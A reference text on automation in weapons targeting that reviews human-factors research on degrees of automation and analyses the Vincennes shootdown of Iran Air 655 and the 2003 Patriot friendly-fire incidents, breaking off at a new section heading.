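Two targeting experiments are weak evidence for a general rule. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA means degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a broader rule, the lumberjack effect, based on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. It is named after the saying that the higher a tree stands, the harder it falls. Under this rule, more automation should improve performance while the machine works and worsen it when the machine fails.

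To test this, the meta-analysis ranked the versions of the aid within each experiment by degree of automation. A version ranked higher if it had a higher level of automation at the same stage, or the same level at a later stage. Manual work had rank 0. The meta-analysis then ranked the results, treating two versions as tied if they did not differ statistically significantly, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

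The measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, ranges from −1 to 1. It is based on comparing every pair of versions to see whether the more automated one did better or worse. If the most automated of three versions did significantly better than the other two, which were tied, tau is 0.816. An experiment with only two versions and a significant difference between them scores 1 or −1, whether the difference was half a second or a crash. Tau therefore measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large the effect is.

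| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results in single experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 12 better with more automation, 3 no change, 1 worse |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.337 | 1 better, 3 no change, 5 worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 2 better, 4 no change, 5 worse |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 2 higher, 4 no change, 6 lower |

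The benefit in routine work is fairly solid. The drawbacks are less consistent, and the result for situation awareness was barely significant (p = 0.049, one-sided). Some of the experiments didn't test awareness directly, so the researchers counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of low awareness. This makes it partly circular to use low awareness to explain those errors.

The finding most relevant to weapons came from a further look at six experiments that compared an aid that only supported analysis with one that helped select an action. Among these, the average tau rose to 0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that the boundary between analysis and action selection is critical. They attributed this to the generation effect, in which people remember what they produce themselves better than what they are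 given. An operator who has been choosing the actions understands the situation better when the automation fails.

However, the −0.90 is the average of only two values, −0.816 and −1, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. This is a reason to take the boundary seriously but hardly enough to establish it.

In the meta-analysis, a breakdown also means that the aid stops working and the person has to take over by hand. In targeting, the greater danger is an aid that keeps working but gives wrong advice. Both targeting experiments are among the 18 in the meta-analysis, but they contributed nothing to its figures for breakdowns or situation awareness. Their results for wrong advice are therefore separate evidence, and are the closest thing in this literature to an officer approving a bad target. These results agree with the meta-analysis, which strengthens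 the case for the boundary.

The ranking provides no way to tell whether a high level of automation at an early stage is more or less automation than a low level at a later one, and none of the 18 experiments compared the two. Yet designers face this choice when they decide between a system that filters out nearly everything and recommends nothing, and one that shows everything and suggests a target.

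### The objection from the control room

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that most of this evidence comes from students who had a few hours of training. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants. When Jamieson and Skraaning set those four apart, the pattern largely disappeared:

- Military personnel who were new to the task of routing drones did worse in routine work with more automation.
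- Active-duty personnel in a futuristic drone scenario showed no effect in either routine performance or situation awareness.
- Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any of the six measures.
- Airline pilots in a full simulator did better in routine work with more automation.

They also ran an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of a power plant. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, and the effect was large. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so rules drawn from simple tasks may not apply to them at all. Several airlines started with a policy that ranked levels of cockpit automation in a fixed order, but dropped it because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in ways that have no natural order.

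The objection is weaker than it looks when applied to automation failures, because only one of the four experiments with non-students, the one with air traffic controllers, has a figure for performance after a breakdown. The airline pilots did worse when their automation failed, and the meta-analysis cites them in its text as an example of the trade-off, but its table has no column for that kind of failure. In 2014 there was therefore little evidence on how professionals perform after failures, with one result supporting the trade-off and one against it.

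Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the lumberjack effect on expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full nuclear simulator. The experiment compared manual work with three degrees of automation in a computerised system that helped crews carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief system. Performance in the failure scenarios did not get worse as automation increased, and situation awareness again improved. They concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

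In their reply, Wickens and colleagues point out that the fault was in the wrong place to test whether people trust an aid too much. A valve in the plant would not close, while the system that guided the operators kept working correctly. One would expect a working aid to help people deal with a broken valve. In the invented missile battery from earlier, a jammed launcher is likewise a fault in the equipment, and good software may help the crew find it. If the software labels a transport aircraft as a bomber, the fault is in the aid, and only this kind of fault tests whether the crew trusts it too much.

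Wickens and colleagues also object to how the study measured situation awareness. Operators had to judge how important readings were in a given situation, which someone with a good general knowledge of the plant could do without knowing whether a particular valve was open or closed. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. It had eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.

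The reply by Wickens and colleagues is convincing about the valve. An experiment in which the aid never errs can't show what happens when it does, and the results for wrong recommendations in simulated battles still stand despite the criticism. But the reply does not provide the missing evidence from professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning do establish that more automation does not always reduce an expert's awareness. A designer who assumed that it did could withhold a useful aid from a competent crew.

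### When the early stages are wrong

So far the information aids look safe, which supports the advice to automate the early stages heavily as long as operators can see the raw data. An experiment described in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) seems to support it too. Participants used three camera views to steer a simulated NASA robot arm past hazards and towards a target. Some worked by hand, some had an orange line on the screen that showed how far they were from the right path, and the rest had an autopilot that followed the line for them.

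Participants practised for several hours with automation that never failed. It also worked in the first six experimental trials, where participants were faster and more accurate with the more automated versions. In the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the guidance line led into a table, and the hazard warning failed too. People with the autopilot did badly. Those with only the guidance line still had to watch the cameras to steer, and the cameras showed the table, so they did about as well as people working by hand.

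Other early-stage aids have done more harm. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, gave controllers an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft but did not suggest how to resolve them. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than manually, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. Missed conflicts showed a slight tendency to do more harm than false alarms. This makes sense because a false alarm at least prompts the controller to check the aircraft, which a missed conflict does not.

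The two results are compatible if what matters is whether the task itself makes people look at the evidence. People had to look at it to steer the arm, but not to wait for an alert, and they don't have to look at it to read a label on a list of targets. The name of the stage is a poor guide to whether a task requires this, because the orange line and the conflict alert both count as help with assessing the situation.

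A filter removes the evidence as well as the need to look at it. Wickens describes a collision aid that displays only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. If the aid picks the wrong aircraft, the pilot may study the display carefully and still collide with one it doesn't show.

None of the experiments above tested a filter that wrongly hides an option. The information aid in the battlefield task left participants to weigh the options themselves, but people cannot weigh an option they never see. We should therefore expect a wrong filter to do at least as much harm as a wrong recommendation, and should not treat the finding that information aids are safe as evidence that filters are safe. This is an inference from how the aids work, and it should be tested.

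A second set of experiments that Wickens describes provides better evidence on whether raw data helps people who receive a recommendation. In these experiments, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid told them to send an aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes, so they could see where a climb would lead.

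The first failure badly hurt the performance of participants without the extra display and hurt those with it much less. The display helped only a little in routine work, so an organisation that judged it on that alone might well leave it out to save money or screen space.

Wickens calls this kind of transparency a possible "free lunch", because it reduced the effects of the failure without losing the benefits of the advice. Here a controller could see the relevant fact, the other aircraft's altitude, at a glance in the side view, whereas footage that takes two minutes to review would slow the decision. The experiment also tested only wrong advice about what to do, and Wickens says that the full comparison, with failures of the early-stage aid as well, remains to be done.

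### From the simulator to a staff at war

Experiments with students at a simulated display can show that the form of a machine's advice matters. In the battlefield experiment, similar people did similar tasks, and the harm from a wrong answer depended on whether the machine had listed the options or ranked them. Experimenters can isolate that effect, but an inquiry into a real strike could not, because it has only one version of events to examine.

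These experiments cannot show how often a particular staff would approve bad targets. The researchers chose the 80% and 60% figures, and participants met wrong advice every few trials. An officer whose system errs once in a thousand cases gets almost no practice at noticing errors, so the experiments may underestimate how likely officers are to miss one. The robot-arm experiment came closer to real use, with one failure after a long run of successes, but several hours of practice are still short compared with months on a real system.

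Expertise could work in the other direction, because an experienced intelligence officer may recognise a misplaced unit or an implausible launcher where a student would see only a symbol. The meta-analysis found no sign that experts avoided the trade-off, but it included only three experiments on experts and so had little chance of detecting a difference. None of the 18 experiments gave participants practice with failures of the aid beforehand. An army could provide such practice quite easily by planting wrong targets in training, and earlier research suggests that this changes how people use an aid.

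The battlefield task also left out the hardest part of a real decision, which is judging whether a target might be a civilian and whether to hold fire. Participants knew that every red unit was an enemy and chose only which to fight and with what, so the worst outcome was a poor match between two military units. An aid that mistakes a civilian for an enemy may get an innocent person killed, which is a graver error than wasting ammunition or losing a battle because enemies were ranked badly. Results from this task can show how readily people follow a ranking, but not how carefully they would check it if they knew it might include a civilian.

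More recent experiments have similar limits. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports an experiment, designed in consultation with Australian defence staff, in which participants chose an uncrewed vehicle for each mission. An automated aid recommended one vehicle as Plan A and another as Plan B, and participants rejected its advice by choosing Plan B. This gives a clear measure of how often people accept the first suggestion, but participants who rejected it still chose an option the machine had supplied. A targeting officer should also be able to ask for a different target or refuse to strike.

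*Transparent systems, opaque results* lists four factors that affect how much people depend on an aid: its reliability, its transparency, the difficulty of the problem, and whether the aid only diagnoses the situation or also recommends an action. Most earlier research on the first three had used aids that only diagnose, so the paper's experiments used one that advises ships how to avoid collisions. Thirty-five years after Crocoll and Coury, research on how people use advice about what to do is still limited.

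In a military staff, several people may review the same target, which gives more chances to catch an error unless each assumes that someone else has checked it. A lawyer may object, or a commander may want a longer target list by the evening. The battlefield experiment tested individuals with no superior waiting for an answer, and they still followed wrong rankings. A second reviewer who sees the same ranking has the same reason to follow it, so adding reviewers is not enough unless at least one of them starts from different evidence.

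## The Aegis cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, but the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The ship's computers had recorded sensor data and many of the operators' button presses, so investigators could compare what the operators believed with the truth.

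Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the events for the US military in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His superiors General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments that partly contradict each other.

According to the record, the ship's computer had the aircraft's altitude and radio code right, but the crew believed otherwise. People often describe nearly the reverse, citing the case as one in which a crew deferred to a computer that had mistaken an airliner for a fighter.

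### What Aegis automates

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a total weapon system, "from detection to kill". The radar automatically finds and follows more than 100 objects, and the computers keep a numbered track of each one's position, course, speed and altitude. Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty* explains that a separate computer applies rules set on board, which the Navy calls doctrine. A rule may, for example, filter out slow seabirds, much like the speed filter in the invented airfield battery.

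Rules can also label objects. One rule on Vincennes marked unknown aircraft as "assumed enemy" if they were at 55,000 feet or higher and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. The Airbus, climbing through 12,000 feet at 380 knots, was far below both minimums. Crowe stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to recognise aircraft types, so people still had to do that.

The crew can choose how much of the firing process to automate. In semi-automatic mode, the computers track a target and work out how to hit it, but a person must order and authorise the shot. This is level 5 at most, and nearer level 4 if the crew must set up the shot step by step. In fully automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets criteria the crew set beforehand. This is level 6 if the crew has time to stop it and level 7 if the crew only finds out afterwards. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a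 naval training text, describes the same choice in another ship-defence system, which either recommends an engagement to its operators or, in automatic mode, fires.

The Pentagon removed the ship's doctrine settings from the public version of the Fogarty report, so the best evidence for the system's mode on 3 July is what the operators had to do. The captain turned a firing key. An officer pressed "engage" several times without choosing a weapon, got the same prompt to select one each time, and finally selected a missile. Another operator requested a guidance radar more than twenty times, but the system rejected the requests because nobody had completed the authorisation. Once he had the radar, he confirmed the order aloud and pressed a button to authorise firing. The first missile left three seconds later. A fully automatic system would not have needed these steps, so the missiles were in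 semi-automatic operation.

Meanwhile, one of the ship's close-in guns was in an automatic anti-aircraft mode with its "hold fire" setting switched on. A single ship can therefore have weapons at different levels of automation at the same time.

### Seven minutes

Vincennes was already in a gunfight with small Iranian boats, one of which had fired at its helicopter. The Airbus took off 27 minutes late from an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

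The table gives Iranian local time and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What the ship's systems recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | A new track over the runway, 47 miles away, at 900 feet | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet; the track number changed | Checked the airline schedule |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a possible F-14 and put that label on the large screen |
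| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Kept warning the aircraft; the captain held his fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, then 14; 11,230 feet, then 12,000 | Reported that the aircraft was descending |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
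| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

An operator first labelled the track an assumed enemy when it crossed the coast, because standing orders required that label for every track from Iran, whether airliner or fighter. Crist later ordered a correction to the guidance. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way towards an "assumed hostile" aircraft even if nobody had mentioned an F-14. If he was right, whoever wrote the order had a good deal of influence over the outcome, much like a commander who sets a threshold.

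Military ships identify aircraft by sending a radio query, which equipment on the aircraft answers with a code. The Airbus answered only in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. But the ship's identification supervisor saw a Mode II code, 1100, that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

The operator selected the Airbus on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the area from which the device picked up replies stayed near the airfield until someone moved it by hand. Fogarty concludes that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the signal, which unusual atmospheric conditions carried to the ship. Crist found this plausible, though nobody could confirm the source.

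Several people also thought they had heard the ship's signals-intelligence section report an F-14, but the section denied doing so. Fogarty believed it probably had, while Crist considered the supervisor's report decisive. A colleague queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode III response, which could not rule out a fighter. Another operator then labeled the track "F-14" on the large screen, where the officers in charge could see one man's mistaken inference next to accurate radar data.

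Vincennes first tracked the Airbus under track number 4474. USS Sides, an American warship about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over a shared data link as 4131. The computers on Vincennes correctly recognized that both numbers referred to one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who still used the old number for the Airbus could then call up the wrong aircraft.

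Some later accounts trace the reports of a descent to this mix-up. Fogarty rules out a crossover on the data link because no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but the reused number was 4474, so this doesn't fully address that explanation. The recordings show that one operator called up the distant aircraft for five seconds. It was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the identification supervisor later remembered, whereas the Airbus was flying at about 380. However, the distant aircraft disappeared from the ship's system forty seconds later, apparently before the main reports of a descent began. The reused number could have added to the confusion, but the evidence that it caused those reports is weak.

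When the Airbus was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the others informed about air tracks, began calling out that it was losing altitude. It was actually climbing, and his own console would have shown this. Fogarty suggests that stress may have led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. He may also have confused the altitude with the range, which was falling, or called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes.

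The officer advising the captain on air defence passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. He later testified, "I had no reason to doubt them." The *Los Angeles Times* article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified him as the officer faulted for inadequate checking. Crowe recommended withdrawing the one censure Crist had issued, and the Secretary of Defense did so.

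### The captain's decision

Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after learning of the possible threat. He was watching the boats, and one of his two main guns had jammed. The large screens could not show altitude, and he normally relied on his officers to read the smaller displays. When one officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgment. He let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it.

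Rogers was waiting for evidence that the aircraft was harmless, but the ship's warnings were unlikely to produce any. Some went out on a military frequency and addressed an "Iranian F-14". Others used the civilian distress frequency, but Fogarty thinks the pilots were probably too busy with air traffic control to listen to it. The crew therefore could not tell an airliner from a hostile aircraft by its silence. Rogers wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles, because his defences were less effective inside that range.

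The regional task force commander had approved the attack on condition that Vincennes first warn the aircraft. He had no usable live data and could not check the ship's reports. He had the formal authority to refuse, but his approval added no new evidence, so he had only nominal control over the identification of the aircraft.

The two superiors disagreed mainly about how much the false descent mattered. Crist wrote that the last report of it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered and could have attacked from its true altitude. Fogarty judged that Rogers acted prudently on what he had been told, but that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

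| Error or contributing step | Stage | Made by | The machine's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every track from Iran treated as an assumed enemy | Analysis | People, through a standing order | Displayed the label |
| Military code attributed to the Airbus | Analysis | A person | The receiver did not follow the selected aircraft |
| "F-14" put on the large screen | Analysis | A person | Showed the label to the senior officers |
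| Track number changed and later reused | Acquisition | Machines, working as designed, and another ship | Made it possible to call up the wrong aircraft |
| Climb reported as a descent | Analysis | A person | Held the correct altitude but could not show it on the large screen |
| Descent report passed on unchecked | Analysis | A person | The officer's console had the correct figure |
| Decision to fire on an airliner | Decision | The captain | No recommendation to fire appears in Fogarty's timeline |
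| Wrong buttons pressed before launch | Action | People | Withheld the missile until they completed the steps |

Most of the errors came before the decision. The mistakes at the action stage did not change who died, though a longer delay might have given someone time to notice that the airliner was climbing.

### Whether stress is explanation enough

A simpler account explains the shootdown by the crew's stress and expectations, without reference to automation. The crew was in combat for the first time, and the ship had just turned so sharply that books and equipment fell off the desks. Before the official release, the *Los Angeles Times*' *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus* reported that investigators blamed the psychological stress of first combat. Fogarty consulted military medical experts, who described "scenario fulfillment", in which people who already expect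 an attack reject or distort information that does not fit that expectation.

This explains the reports of a descent better than automation does. No display showed the Airbus descending before the missile hit, so the error was not automation bias. The officers wrongly trusted one another's spoken reports over their consoles.

The crew of USS Sides saw the same aircraft climbing, and some of them shouted that it was commercial. Their captain decided that it was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. The available data were therefore good enough to support the right judgement. But the Airbus was not flying towards Sides, and Sides was not in a gunfight, so a mistake would have been less dangerous to his ship. The contrast supports stress as an explanation for the shootdown, but it does not show that the equipment played no part.

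Stress cannot explain why the receiver kept monitoring the airfield after the Airbus had left, or why the captain's large screen showed a fighter label without an altitude. The equipment had linked a stray signal to the selected aircraft, which appeared to support what the crew expected. If stress were the whole explanation, changing the equipment would do little good, yet Fogarty and Crowe both called for changes. Fogarty found that Aegis had "functioned as designed" but recommended making the receiver follow the selected track and considering altitude for the large screen. Crowe wanted displays that separated crucial information from the rest.

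How much each factor mattered depends partly on whether Crist or Crowe was right about the false report of a descent. If that report tipped the decision, the most important error was probably a stressed person's misreading of correct data. If Rogers would have fired anyway, the early labels, the standing order and the way the ship handled identification signals matter more. Either way, people decided the airliner was a target, and the machines made some of the judgements behind that decision easier to get wrong and harder to correct.

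### Stage profile

The stage ratings below apply the cut-offs given earlier to the missile engagement on 3 July 1988. They are this reference's own; neither the Navy nor Fogarty rated Aegis by stage.

| Stage | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition (sensing) | High | The radar searched and tracked by itself, and rules could remove tracks from the picture |
| Information analysis (assessment) | Moderate | Computers combined radar data, identification codes and other ships' reports into one track; people identified the aircraft |
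| Decision selection (decision) | Low, level 2 | People chose the target, and the system prompted an officer to select a weapon; semi-automatic operation can reach level 5, and fully automatic operation level 6 or 7 |
| Action implementation (weapon release) | Moderate | People ordered and authorised the shot; the system launched and guided the missiles, which depended on a ship's radar that the crew could in principle have switched off |

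## Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software reported enemy missiles that did not exist and people accepted the reports, whereas on USS Vincennes people misidentified the aircraft even though the computer had its altitude right. The same Patriot batteries also stopped real Iraqi missiles, so anything that slows Patriot down could lead to deaths too.

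### From a radar track to a launch

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. A typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the think tank CSIS. The control station is a compartment on a truck where two soldiers sit side by side at radar screens. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

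The radar finds and tracks objects by itself. The computer compares each object's flight path and other features with stored criteria, and treats the lack of a friendly identification signal as a sign that the object is hostile. It then displays a symbol for the type of object, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. For a ballistic missile, it also estimates the launch point and the point of impact, which helps separate urgent threats from others. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, cites a US military spokesperson who said that Patriot units did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were likely to land.

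John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, which is level 5 of the ten levels of automation. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is level 6. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

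Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are more likely. Once an engagement begins in automatic mode, operators have few chances to influence it. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use this mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, however, Iraqi Scud missiles left operators too little time to handle each step, so crews switched to automatic. After the war, the Army was very confident in the results.

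THAAD, which intercepts longer-range ballistic missiles, leaves weapon release to a person, so *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* rates its automation of action implementation as low. A Patriot battery in automatic mode can fire without human action. Patriot seems to have the greater need for a person at this step, since it is more likely to have friendly aircraft in its airspace.

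### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado had just begun to descend as it returned to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal, coming straight at them. They fired, killing both airmen instantly.

The British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), reports that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Like the standing order on Vincennes, they made the aircraft look hostile before anyone in the Patriot crew had judged it.

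The battery's crew checked for a friendly signal by sending an encrypted query, but the Tornado did not answer because its equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not use a simpler code that all coalition aircraft carried, because nobody had loaded it into the battery. A power failure might have prevented that reply too, but the inquiry still counted the missing code as a contributory factor.

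The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The crew fired at the Tornado without approval from a higher headquarters. The rules let them fire in self-defence, and US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

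### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby, so a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target. The standby practice in effect moved the system from level 6 back towards level 5.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings on the downing of Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 on 2 April, as he and another F/A-18 pilot flew back to their aircraft carrier from the Karbala area of central Iraq. One battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, detected the aircraft and concluded that it was a missile heading for the battery. Each unit's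 report made the others more confident. But the batteries used the same kind of equipment and could make the same mistake, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

Central Command concluded that the command post then ordered two missiles launched. But in Hawley's account, the tactical director, the officer in charge there, said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. If Hawley is right, the tactical director gave the human approval that units had added after the Tornado shootdown without realising it.

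In *Blue On Blue* (2004), Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, reconstructed the event from unnamed sources. According to Riggs, the operators could have pressed a tab to see the target's speed, which would have shown whether it was moving like a missile or an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone could look. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen also showed the second F/A-18 as a missile. That crew had orders to launch but had more time, so its officers examined the flight data and held their fire.

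The sources also disagree about what the radar had detected. According to Central Command, the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley believes that electromagnetic interference created a track where there was no object, and that the interceptor, which steers itself in its final seconds, searched for the missile and found White's aircraft instead. The difference matters for the remedy because a speed check would expose an aircraft labelled as a missile but might not expose a false track with a missile's speed. Riggs reports that the battalion's data recorders were not working, so investigators could not replay the engagement as they had for Vincennes.

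### The F-16 that fired on a battery

In the third incident, a US F-16 attacked a Patriot battery. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving automated systems, the pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted him, assumed it was Iraqi and fired a missile at it. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter, and that the pilot hit a radar. The soldiers nearby thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire.

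The pilot was in a similar position to the crew that shot down the Tornado. He had an alert that he was under threat, no quick way to check who had triggered it, and good reason to think that waiting might kill him. Unlike in the Tornado case, the battery did not fire, so the error was not a Patriot crew approving a bad target.

| | Tornado, 23 March | F/A-18, 2 April | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's classification | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile | Cockpit warning of a radar; Patriot's own label for the F-16 not reported |
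| Time available | About a minute, or under ten seconds; sources differ | Seconds | Not reported |
| Information to check | Friendly signal (no reply); radio link through another battery | Speed and other flight data; reports from other units | The cockpit warning |
| Who authorised fire | The battery's crew, in self-defence | The battalion command post, perhaps unintentionally | The F-16 pilot |
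| Deaths | 2 | 1 | None reported |

### Whether the crews could have overruled the system

The British inquiry put the decision time in the Tornado engagement at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Neither source explains when its timing starts, and they may be measuring different parts of the engagement. The longer figure seems better supported, because the inquiry had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

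The crew could have radioed the neighbouring battery and perhaps seen the track change course if they had a minute, but in ten seconds they could have done little more than read the symbol and see that no friendly signal had come back. Whichever figure is right, the crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, and the Army had trained them to fire early.

Later events suggest that crews could overrule Patriot when they had a reason to doubt it. The day after White's death, the battery that had shot him down showed fifteen ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. Holding fire looks wise in hindsight, but it could have been disastrous if even one of the missiles had been real.

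Crews could have learned to doubt Patriot's missile tracks before the invasion. Riggs had already watched false tracks appear on the battalion's screens in Kuwait. Once, an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, ran into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer sent daily reports of the false tracks up the chain of command. A battery in Jordan had seen them too, but an internal Army report found that nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks in the simulator, so crews couldn't practise telling them from real ones.

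### Hawley's explanation

Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory to find out how the branch had reached the point where such accidents were almost inevitable. Vane was worried about operators who had almost nothing to do all day and then had a minute of panic.

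In the 2007 report, Hawley traces the problem to the system's design. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the remaining jobs to the operators, without finding out whether people could do them. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation". One of those jobs was to catch the computer's misclassifications. Tests had shown for years that Patriot made them, but training and procedures did not reflect the results. Everyone assumed the crew would compensate, and no test checked whether they could.

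The Army's culture and training made this worse. After 1991, it taught crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Crews practised fixed drills until they could do them smoothly, so they had little experience of judging whether a track made sense. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the control station and the battalion command post. By the start of the war, automation bias was close to official policy, and Hawley does not blame the operators for doing what the Army had taught them.

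Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew keeps its formal authority but has little in practice. US rules had long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but nobody had defined the term clearly. In Hawley's experience, developers and users felt they had met the requirement if "a warm body" was at the controls.

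The two shootdowns also have a more technical explanation. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, listed the poor performance of the encrypted identification system as the first of three shortfalls. The others were weak links between air-defence units and an operating method that relied too heavily on automation. The Patriot crew would not have fired on the Tornado if its transponder had worked, however badly the Army had trained them.

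The Board also pointed to the large number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi missiles, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile. Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, but these two shootdowns made up 18% of the eleven engagements US batteries carried out. The share is high because real targets were rare, as in the invented list of 258 targets.

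Better identification equipment would reduce the number of false alarms that reach a crew, but it would not help the crew recognise those that still did. Hawley explains why crews failed to recognise them. His account deserves some caution, because he is judging events he had predicted and his profession benefits if human factors are the cause. But the British inquiry, which had no such interest, also listed training and firing doctrine among the contributory factors.

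Hawley's team proposed redesigning the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers, rather than the automated system, made the final decision to fire. The team also proposed developing real expertise in the crews, which requires years of practice with difficult and confusing cases, not just more hours of the same drills. The Defense Science Board likewise called for more operator control and for training that included unexpected events.

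### What slower fire would have cost

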